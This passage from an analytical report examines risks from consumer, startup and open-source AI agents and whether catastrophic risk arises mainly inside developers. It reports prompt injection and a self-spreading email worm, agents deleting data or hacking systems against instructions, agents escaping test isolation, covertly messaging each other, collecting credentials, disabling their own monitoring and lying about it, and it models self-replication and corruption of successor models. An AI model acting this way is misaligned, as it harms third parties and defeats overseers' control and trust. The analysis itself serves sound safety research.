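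Meta can train its models on interactions with Muse unless people opt out, so, as with Anthropic's consumer plans, people's habits can affect training more directly than a bank's do. Users who approve nearly every request could teach the next agent to ask less often, though there is no public evidence that this has happened. On balance, consumer demand seems to push developers gently towards more autonomy, and distrust mostly affects how they package it.

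### Fraud, data loss and larger harms

Most of the harm from consumer agents is likely to be ordinary. In an attack called prompt injection, hidden text on a web page tells the agent to forward a private email or reveal a password, and the agent may mistake this for its user's instructions. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* describes recent research in which malicious pages tricked browsing agents into exposing credentials from logged-in accounts. In Anthropic's August 2025 tests of an early version of its Chrome agent, such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% of the time with them. By November, Anthropic had reduced the rate to about 1% with a newer model.

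Even a 1% attack success rate matters when many people use agents. If 10 million people use them and each agent meets one well-made attack a year, 100,000 attacks succeed. At an average loss of $500, that comes to $50 million a year. Card fraud already costs more than $30 billion a year worldwide, so attacks on consumer agents would add well under 1% to that total.

The calculation treats the attacks as independent, but millions of agents may run on the same model and share the same weakness. One attack that took $100 from each of 10 million users would cost them $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. An attack could also spread by itself. In 2024 researchers built a test worm that passed between AI email assistants through the text of the messages they handled. Muse's approval step would slow such a worm, and a developer can switch off agents in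 its own cloud within minutes. It can't do that with agents that people install and run themselves. A billion-dollar theft would seriously harm its victims, but it would be far less severe than mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

A consumer agent would also have difficulty escaping, because the model's weights stay on the developer's servers and the user's browser exchanges only text, images and instructions with them. To copy itself, the agent would first have to break into those servers from outside. Approval settings wouldn't stop a malicious person from using a consumer agent to plan an attack, because that person would be approving the agent's actions.

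## Startups and open-source agents outside formal procurement

A plumbing firm with six employees can use a credit card to rent an "AI employee" from a startup, or one of the plumbers can install free agent software on an old laptop. Neither choice involves a security questionnaire or a compliance officer. Small firms often want an agent because they are short of staff, so they are unlikely to have anyone free to check its work.

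### What the startups sell

Cognition launched its coding agent, Devin, in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". A customer describes a task in a chat message. Devin then writes and tests the code on its own computer in the cloud and submits a pull request, a proposed change to the customer's code. Replit's Agent builds and hosts whole apps, often for people who can't program. In September 2025, Replit advertised a version that could work for 200 minutes at a stretch. Air AI sold a phone agent that it said could hold calls of up to 40 minutes.

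| | Devin | Replit Agent | Air AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised as | An AI software engineer | An agent that builds an app from a description | A phone agent that can replace customer-service staff |
| What it does | Writes and tests code, then proposes the change | Writes, tests and hosts the app | Makes and answers calls, though the company's claims for it led to a lawsuit |
| Who approves its actions | The customer's programmers, if they choose to | The person who asked for the app | Nobody during a call |
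| Main buyers | Companies, under contract | Individuals, small firms and company teams | Entrepreneurs and small businesses |

Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts the visible work of coding agents on public GitHub. Devin opened 10,623 pull requests in one week of late October, up from about 680 a week in September 2025 but down 45% from four weeks earlier. Amplifying's ratios of annualised revenue to visible output imply about $490 million a year for Cognition, Devin's developer, and about $1 billion for Replit, though the Replit figure is based on the company's own revenue target. Claude Code probably brought in over $17 billion in 2026, so these startups are a small part of the market for autonomous agents.

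Successful startups don't stay outside procurement for long. Goldman Sachs began testing Devin in 2025, and 11 of the 15 coding agents with published enterprise profiles have SOC 2 reports, from a security audit that corporate buyers commonly ask for. But SOC 2 covers how a company protects its customers' data and doesn't require anyone to check what an agent does.

Many customers check this work lightly. Amplifying sampled 268 agent pull requests that established public projects had merged into their code last summer. Only 44% had a human reviewer other than the author. Most of Devin's had none, and the median unreviewed request was merged after 20 minutes, compared with nearly two hours for reviewed ones. Whoever set the task may still have read the code, and companies may be stricter with their private projects. Lax review also extends beyond startups' agents. Most merged requests from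 OpenAI's Codex had no second reviewer, although people reviewed almost all of those from GitHub's Copilot agent.

### Tests and exaggerated claims

Advertising for these products has often overstated what they could do. In January 2025 the research company Answer.AI published a test in which Devin completed three of 20 tasks. Two months later, TechCrunch reported that the data company ZoomInfo had tried an AI sales representative from the startup 11x and found that it did significantly worse than human staff. Better models have since improved products of this kind. Cognition reported that customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests in 2025, up from 34% a year before.

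Independent tests are still scarce, partly because many companies give outsiders no way to test their agents. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tested an assistant called Fo but had to leave out its closest commercial rivals, which run only inside their makers' services. It instead compared Fo with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can install. Small firms mostly have to rely on advertising, whereas a bank could demand a trial before signing a contract.

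An agent that acts on its own can do more damage than one that fails to start. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's Agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it not to change anything. Replit apologised and began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. A bank's engineers would have insisted on that safeguard before they started.

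The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Air AI in August 2025, alleging that the company deceived buyers by claiming, among other things, that its tool could operate autonomously and let them replace employees or avoid hiring any, according to DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025). Air AI advertised to entrepreneurs and small businesses with promises about growth and earnings, according to the law firm Benesch. The FTC said some buyers lost as much as $250,000. Air AI has since settled, according to Everything-PR's *What Is Operation AI Comply?*.

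The FTC had earlier pursued DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised to replace a $200 billion legal industry. The agency alleged that the service could not substitute for a human lawyer's expertise, and DoNotPay also settled.

These cases restrain what startups say much more than what their agents do. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FTC pursues false statements about AI products but has cut back enforcement over what the products can do. The agency also protects businesses that buy products because of false claims, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described such cases as a way to encourage growth in the AI market, according to DLA Piper (2026). This policy poses little risk to a startup whose agent works without supervision. A startup that falsely advertises this ability could satisfy the FTC by either toning down the advertisement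 or making the agent more autonomous.

### The models behind the startups

Most of these startups rent their models from frontier developers. Replit builds on Anthropic's Claude, for example, and Cognition uses several companies' models alongside its own. The developer's filters therefore usually apply to the startup's customers too.

Developers have a lot of power over startups that rely on their models. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding startup Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. It did so for commercial reasons, because OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and it restored access after Cognition bought the company instead. A developer worried about safety could cut off access just as fast.

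AI developers' usage terms restrict startups too, but mostly in fields where regulated buyers are already cautious. Since October 2025, OpenAI's policies have banned customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as credit, insurance and medicine. They don't require human approval for a sales email or a change to an app. Developers also catch some violations late. Anthropic, for example, has earned revenue from customers before catching them breaking its rules.

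For now, these startups mainly cause ordinary harm, such as lost data, faulty code, nuisance calls and money wasted on products that don't work. A startup's agent can do little that the same model couldn't do for any other customer, so these startups add little catastrophic risk beyond what the developer creates by selling the model. Better models would increase the risk, because thousands of lightly supervised agents give a model more chances to do something seriously wrong, but the developer could tighten its filters for all of them at once.

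A frontier developer loses that control if a startup stops paying for access to its models. Cognition built its SWE-1.5 coding model, released in October 2025, on an open-source base. A startup that does this saves on fees and is no longer bound by a frontier developer's usage terms.

### How a hobbyist's agent comes to run unattended

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. Its owner sends it requests through an ordinary messaging app and usually runs it on a personal computer. It has four main parts:

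- The model chooses each action. OpenClaw has no model of its own, so the owner connects one, usually by pasting in a key for a developer's API.
- Tool connections carry out the actions. They can cover files, a browser, email and the command line, through which the agent can run almost any program on the computer.
- Memory consists of stored notes and past conversations, which let the agent pick up an old task or remember its owner's preferences.
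- A schedule wakes the agent when nobody has written to it. By default it checks for work every 30 minutes.

Owners tend to give an agent access one task at a time. An owner might begin by asking for a summary of the morning's email, which requires only permission to read it. Answering routine messages requires permission to send, booking a restaurant requires a browser logged in to the owner's accounts, and fixing a broken script requires the command line. A month later, the agent can do nearly everything its owner can do on that computer. At a bank, someone would have had to approve each of those connections, but here one person agreed to all of them, probably without ever reviewing the whole list.

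The schedule then lets the agent work without its owner. United Nations University describes OpenClaw as a program that stays on in the background and keeps reading files, sending emails and running commands while its owner sleeps. Some owners deliberately extend their agent's reach. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes a user who found that the biggest improvement came from "letting the agent improve its own environment". Others are careful. Another user in the same research gives each agent its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates it from everything else.

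OpenClaw can isolate untrusted code in a similar way, but this protection is off by default, even in version 2.0, which came out in August 2026. That version is much easier to install, which brings in people who are less likely to know that they should turn the protection on.

Running an agent on a schedule also costs money. If the agent loads 20,000 tokens of instructions and memory each time it runs and then writes 500, each check costs about 14 cents at the Claude Opus 4.5 prices in the earlier coding example. Forty-eight checks a day cost $6.60, or about $200 a month, not counting any work the agent does.

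Agents built this way can finish long jobs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) tested whether OpenClaw, running on Claude Opus 4.6, could get an iPhone app through Apple's submission process. People had to step in four times for reasons other than the agent's own mistakes. They restarted OpenClaw after a crash, gave an approval that the researchers required, and dealt with security prompts that Apple doesn't let software answer. The agent also uploaded screenshots with obvious formatting errors.

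### OpenClaw's reach and its accidents

OpenClaw is the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history, according to *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026). Steinberger says more than 18,000 people reported a problem or proposed a change in its first eight months, and almost 3,000 have contributed code (The AI Corner). These numbers measure enthusiasm among programmers rather than how many people use OpenClaw.

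*ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March 2026 that found more than 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet. Over 15,000, about 3%, had known flaws that would let an outsider take control. Steinberger designed the software to run on a trusted home computer, but many owners exposed it to the internet by mistake or ran it on a rented server. The count leaves out copies behind a home router's firewall and may include abandoned ones. A reasonable guess is that several hundred thousand to a few million people have run it.

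Most of the known accidents have been small. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked her agent to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until she approved. It had followed this rule in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to shorten its record of the conversation, and the shortened version left out the rule. Willison recounts that the agent then began deleting email and continued despite her repeated requests to stop.

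Her rule was only a text instruction to the model. A bank would have enforced it through permission settings, which still work if the model loses the instruction. People who run OpenClaw can set up similar controls, but nobody requires them to.

Other accidents affected people who had never agreed to deal with an agent. That same month, an OpenClaw agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code change. In August, an agent trying to get its owner into a gym class reportedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list (Bonk, 2026, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*). Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* adds that the agent apologised afterwards. Losing a place in a gym class is trivial, but breaking into a computer system to get one is overreach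 that would be dangerous in a more capable agent.

Cautious institutions have had little effect on OpenClaw's spread. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted its use at state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, while several local governments announced support for companies that build on it. Businesses may have more influence if the project's volunteers want them as users. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, by Osawa and Drew, describes volunteers torn between keeping it an experimental project for hackers and making it a tool that companies can rely on. But anyone who dislikes the result can keep using an old version or change the code.

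Startups have begun selling OpenClaw to people who couldn't install it themselves. AI.com, whose founder paid $70 million for the domain, advertised a secure version that required no technical skill. Willison (2026) thought it looked like vaporware because in February people could only reserve a username.

### Hosted models and open weights

OpenClaw is open-source, but many of its users connect it to a hosted model, which stays on its developer's servers. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate Claude plans with outside agent software, starting with OpenClaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that some users faced bills up to 50 times as high. Bills could rise sharply because agents can use far more computation than a flat-rate subscription paid for. In the earlier calculation, an idle agent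 used $200 of computation a month, ten times the price of a $20 subscription. In May Anthropic let subscribers use outside agents again, but with a separate monthly credit (Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026)).

Anthropic changed the terms to control its costs rather than the agents' behaviour. But a developer that can change the terms for every OpenClaw user at once can also suspend a single account, or cut off all of them if the agents become dangerous. Nobody can recall OpenClaw's code, but the agents can't run without a model.

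The owner can respond by connecting a different model. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) ran the agent on MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese open-weight model, by changing only the settings. Unless the owner has downloaded such a model's weights, the company hosting it can still refuse service.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, improve the model's safeguards or withdraw existing copies. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

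Some advantages of open-weight models appeal to cautious buyers. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so no patient data leaves the building, and no supplier can alter or retire the model the hospital has tested. A hospital that rejected Anthropic's 30-day retention rule might choose an open-weight model to keep its data in-house. Caution about data could therefore increase support for the kind of model that is hardest to control, though the effect is probably small at present because few businesses that pay for AI use open-source models.

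### How far open-weight models lag

Estimates of the gap between the best open-weight and closed models range from about four to ten months:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many tests.
- AISI found a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months in October 2026, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in the lead.
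- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall in its April 2026 tests, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.
- *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones.

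The difference between public and private tests suggests that the shorter estimates understate how far open models lag. Developers can train on public questions or similar tasks, deliberately or not, and a model trained this way may do worse on unfamiliar work. About six months seems a reasonable central estimate of the lag, but it could be longer for unusual or open-ended tasks.

The gap also depends on the task. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the newest frontier models in hacking tests. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step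 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5, TechInformed reports. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, had averaged step 11.

All these comparisons use models that are publicly available or that governments have tested, but frontier developers' staff have access to more advanced ones. If the three-month head start Anthropic's researchers had with Mythos Preview is typical, open-weight models are roughly nine months behind the best models developers use internally.

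Running the largest open-weight models takes a server with several expensive chips, though anyone can rent one. Models that run on ordinary computers are further behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

A six-month lag means a developer's safeguards can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for only about that long, unless the makers of open models decide not to release it. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, they would reach the same level between August and November. AISI warns that the lag may not hold for jumps this large. But by late October, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for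 Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

### How much risk the open route adds

Running OpenClaw on a hosted model adds little catastrophic risk today. People have lost email, time or reputation in the accidents so far, and the model's developer could cut off an agent that did something worse. Open-weight models already add some risk through misuse. According to TechInformed, British and American testers concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it access. That ability would help criminals more than it would threaten civilisation. But an attack could pass the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk well before it threatened anyone's control over AI. The WannaCry worm of 2017 is commonly thought to have done billions of dollars of damage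 without any AI.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports two views on whether the same models help defenders enough to make up for this. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Papadatos is more convincing about small organisations, which are slow to install fixes and have no security team to run a defensive agent. The article also says the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far.

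The danger would grow most if open-weight models became good enough to keep themselves running. An agent on a hosted model would have to steal the weights to copy itself, but an agent on an open-weight model could download them again. If it also had a command line, a schedule and access to its owner's payment card, it could rent a server and start a second copy there. It would then have to avoid notice and earn or steal enough to pay for computing power. Today's open models probably couldn't do this for long. More capable models would have a better chance, and they could also use computers running badly secured home agents. A hosting company could shut down the copies it found on its own servers, but nobody could shut down every copy at once.

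## Whether catastrophic risk arises mainly inside developers

Only some of the catastrophic risk from autonomous agents arises inside developers. An agent there could tamper with the training of a new model before that model had any customers, but an agent running on downloaded weights could also copy itself between computers far from any frontier developer. The fifth link in the argument, that developers' internal use matters for catastrophic risk, holds if a fair share of the risk arises inside developers. Whether most of it does is harder to say. That share limits how much a bank's caution could reduce the risk, even if the other four links were sound.

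### The argument for looking inside

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* appeared in January 2025, when many developers' safety policies concentrated on testing a model shortly before release. METR argued that a powerful model can harm the public before it is released. A thief could copy it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended. Cars and toys mainly endanger the people who buy them, so testing those products before sale makes more sense. Stix and colleagues made a similar argument three months later, and Pistillo and colleagues updated it in November 2026.

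The argument begins with the claim that developers use their strongest models internally before anyone else gets them. This was a prediction in early 2025 and has since come true. For example, Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos Preview before most customers could. OpenAI has also trained research models that it never meant to release.

Developers also give models more access and fewer safeguards in internal use. Kwon and Casper note that developers often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Employees may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and one AI system can call on several others with little human involvement. These are current practices, but outsiders don't know how common each is.

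Outsiders see little of what models do inside AI developers. Kwon and Casper contrast AI developers with American nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must submit detailed plans before a trial. AI developers mostly choose what to reveal about internal use. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were an exception, but Anthropic agreed to them voluntarily and redacted much of the evidence.

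The next step in the argument is that a developer unknowingly gives research work to a misaligned agent. People have observed only part of this. Agents have repeatedly broken rules to finish a task, but no developer has reported finding a model in use with a lasting secret aim of its own. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it did not believe Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, but weak tests limit how reassuring this is. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from some that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus.

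The rest of the argument is a prediction. A misaligned agent with access to research could corrupt its successor's training data, slow safety work or spoil the tests that would have exposed the successor's faults. Pistillo and colleagues call the result a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the faults of the agents that built it and is more capable of acting on them. Anthropic includes altered safety research among the dangers it assesses.

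How bad the cycle gets depends mostly on how reliably faults pass from one model to the next. Suppose that ordinary training gives each new model a serious hidden fault with probability q, and that a faulty model passes its fault on, without the developer noticing, with probability h. After many generations, the chance that the current model is faulty settles at

q / (1 − h(1 − q)).

If q is 2% and agents never pass on their faults, the chance stays at 2%. If they pass them on half the time, it settles at about 4%, and if they pass them on nine times in ten, at about 17%. If they always pass them on, it reaches 18% after ten generations and keeps climbing towards certainty. These numbers are invented, but they show that the cycle is much worse than ordinary misalignment only if agents are very good at passing on their faults. Doing so currently looks difficult. Kutasov and colleagues found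 that even developers working openly struggle to train a trait that carries over to new situations, and an agent would have to do it in secret. Agents that were much better at research than their human supervisors might manage it.

Human review could break the cycle, but people can be slow to act. Pistillo and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's monitoring software flagged an agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run still took two and a half hours, enough time for an agent that takes 30 seconds per step to take 300 more steps. A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags, people at Anthropic would need about two years to read them at their usual rate of 50 a week, though they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

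Even an aligned model could be dangerous inside a developer if a few executives or employees had sole access to it and it was far more capable than other models. They could use it to outmanoeuvre competitors, regulators or elected governments. Stix and colleagues fear that very fast automated research could let a company gather power without outsiders noticing, which could disrupt democratic institutions. METR adds that the public probably doesn't want a handful of people deciding in secret how to use such systems. This risk is still a prediction, with no known case.

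Banks are most likely to get developers to train models for greater reliability, which wouldn't help prevent misuse by insiders. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is less likely to escape human control, but it is also a better tool for an insider with bad intentions.

### What happened in 2026

Between July and October 2026, a series of disclosures revealed that agents from four frontier developers had acted on real systems without permission.

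| Developer of the agents | Setting | Known harm | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | OpenAI's own tests of hacking ability | Agents took credentials and limited private data from Hugging Face and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | July; public on 21 July |
| OpenAI (Medicare) | Internal deployment, according to Pistillo and colleagues | An agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, with minor direct effects | June; the Australian government learned of it in September |
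| Anthropic (four incidents) | Hacking tests that a contractor built | Models took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data; planted software ran on 15 outside systems | From January; public on 30 July and 9 September |
| Anthropic (British test) | A hacking test at the AI Security Institute (AISI) | Mythos 5's actions affected real people and organisations | Public on 4 August |
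| Anthropic (smaller cases) | Tests and internal use | Minimal, though some cases involved American government websites | Public on 9 October |
| Google | A contractor's hacking test | Gemini got into three companies' systems | May; public on 18 September |
| Meta | A hacking test linked to the same contractor | A model got into another company's system | Public in August |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the first case, in which OpenAI had set its agents hacking exercises, some of which may have had no known solution. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, divided up the work and looked for answers on outside systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other.

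Most of these agents were pursuing a higher score, not power, and many continued for days after finding the answer they needed because they wrongly predicted that grading would require more. But some left their own exercises and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the whole group. This is a small, real example of agents gathering resources for general use, which theorists of loss of control had long predicted.

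The rule-breaking had begun in training. By mid-May, agents were leaving each other messages during training runs for models that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Training then reinforced some of the cheating, which may have made the model behind the July incident more likely to cheat. METR had warned 16 months earlier that agents might misbehave even during training.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An internal team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how far it went. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company was unaware of the attack while it was under way. OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their independent account can't establish what went wrong in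 training in May and June.

The Medicare breach is less well documented. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister said the breach's direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic's models made a different kind of mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, when in fact a configuration error had left them connected. They treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise. The three models responded differently as evidence mounted that the targets were real:

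- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued.
- Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but talked itself out of the idea, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.
- An internal research model, the newest, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic sees these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the early part of each run, but less so for Opus 4.7, which had enough information to stop. The trend from oldest to newest is encouraging, but it comes from three separate accidents rather than a controlled comparison.

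Google's case resembles Anthropic's. Gemini treated three companies' websites as within the scope of its test, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google says the model stopped each time it identified the websites as real. The contractor, Irregular, said the same problem had affected other developers. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents linked to Irregular. Meta said its incident involved neither an escape from a test environment nor a sophisticated attack.

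Much of the pattern in the incidents at four developers traces back to one contractor's faulty tests, so the incidents are not four independent pieces of evidence. The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence of dangerous behaviour, because OpenAI's models got round controls meant to isolate them.

Routine work has produced milder incidents that may be more relevant to research agents, since nobody had asked these agents to attack anything. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal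 use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or accessed data that it should have had to pay for. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents, and it briefed the White House on the ones that involved government websites.

An agent that weakens its own monitoring comes close to what the misalignment cycle requires. Doing so is still far from corrupting a successor, which no known agent has done.

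### Whether the incidents all began inside

According to Pistillo and colleagues, all of these cases began in internal deployment, and together they are the first real examples of "bounded" loss of control. They define bounded events as ones that could do great damage but that people can still contain, possibly at great cost. The cases have done little actual harm so far, so the label is based on the harm they might have done.

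The claim about where the incidents began is only roughly right. The clearest exception is the British test, which was run by a government institute, AISI, rather than by Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Stix and colleagues, who include several of the researchers in Pistillo's group, define internal deployment narrowly, and neither AISI's test nor a contractor's clearly fits their definition.

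Ordinary users' agents have caused incidents too. In August, an OpenClaw agent working for its owner reportedly hacked a gym's booking system. The harm was trivial, but the direct effects of the Medicare breach were also minor, so it is hard to see why only one incident should count.

A more defensible claim is that the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened outside ordinary customer use, mainly in tests. This is weaker support for the argument about research agents, because the models in those tests were told to hack and ran without the filters that protect released models. Anthropic says those filters would have blocked the behaviour. The incidents confirm that models can be more dangerous inside a developer than at a bank, but they are weaker evidence of how an agent behaves when its task is to improve a training method.

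How incidents come to light also skews the sample. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, and first searched 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mainly from its own tests, training environments and agents, and found nothing else as severe. Such a search is unlikely to find an incident at a customer. A customer such as a bank keeps its own logs, may have limited what Anthropic can retain, and has little reason to publicise an agent's mistake. Victims may not notice either. Neither of the two affected companies Anthropic had reached by late July had detected the intrusion.

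Other pressures hide internal incidents. The contractor told Google about the Gemini incident in late July, but the public learned of it only in September, from the Wall Street Journal. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google felt the incident didn't require public disclosure. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google was by then one of the few developers that hadn't reported a lapse of this kind. The law wouldn't necessarily have forced an earlier announcement. California's reporting duty covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but the reports go to the state rather than the public. Kwon and Casper add that the state cannot independently verify them.

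These cases therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of incidents happen inside developers. Even within tests, the incident rate varied from about one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first search (six of 141,006 runs) to about one in five in AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, while Anthropic's figure covers every run in which the model could have obtained it. Most of the difference probably comes from how the testers set up the exercises and what they counted, not from the model.

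### The argument for looking outside

Misuse is the best reason to think that much of the risk arises outside developers. Most people who would want to launch a major cyberattack or biological attack don't work for an AI developer, so they need access to a model from outside. METR concedes in a footnote that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. A biological attack would also take materials, equipment and laboratory skill, but it could kill far more people than the kind of cyberattack seen so far.

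The cyber danger has grown quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had never succeeded. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so attempts on 1,000 such networks would cost about $168,000, less than many companies pay one security engineer in a year.

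Real attacks would be harder, because the simulated network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also switched off OpenAI's safeguards, which a customer asking for the same attack would first have to get past. Someone who had stolen the model or worked at OpenAI might not have to. The result is therefore evidence for both sides, since it shows how much damage outside misuse could do and how much depends on the developer keeping the unrestricted model secure.

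Developers may also be missing some forms of misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect. A developer can examine its own research cluster but can't foresee every tool that millions of customers will connect.

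Failures can also emerge from many agents interacting after release. The Hugging Face incident happened inside a developer, but it shows how this could work. Agents adopted goals from other agents without reliably questioning them. One hesitated over an unauthorised action until another told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. If agents belonging to thousands of companies and households dealt with each other every day, a bad instruction could spread among them in much the same way. No developer would see all the messages, and testing each agent alone might not reveal the problem. There is no known large-scale case so far.

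Dangerous abilities also don't stay inside developers for long. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the models involved in the Hugging Face incident. If open-weight models are about nine months behind internal ones, as estimated earlier, that would happen around April 2027. A dangerous ability may therefore first appear inside a developer but do most of its harm after it spreads.

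Kapoor and colleagues think organisational change sets the pace of AI's effects, which is a more general reason to look for catastrophic risk outside developers. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Research on training methods includes both kinds of task, while taking control of a society would involve many open-ended problems. An AI that is very good at improving test scores may therefore be much worse at seizing power.

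This is a good account of how AI changes an economy, but it applies less well to uninvited agents. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face's servers without Hugging Face having adopted them, and a malicious user can attack a company that hasn't bought any agents. The pace at which organisations adopt AI can't slow such an attack, though it may affect how much damage the attack does, because a well-defended company loses less. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence, and the incidents support this, since several victims hadn't noticed that anyone was in their systems.

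### Where each danger arises

Over the next few years, loss of control is most likely to begin inside a developer, because the strongest models have the most access and the fewest safeguards there. Misuse is most likely to come from outside. A reasonable guess is that between a third and two-thirds of catastrophic risk arises inside developers, but the incidents of 2026 can't narrow that range much. People will favour the top of the range if they expect misaligned agents to hide their goals well, and the bottom if they worry most about engineered diseases.

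The fifth link holds anywhere in that range, though it weakens the chain further. In the earlier illustration, a twentieth of the pressure from regulated buyers reached developers' internal use. If internal use accounts for half of catastrophic risk, only a fortieth of the original pressure acts on total risk.

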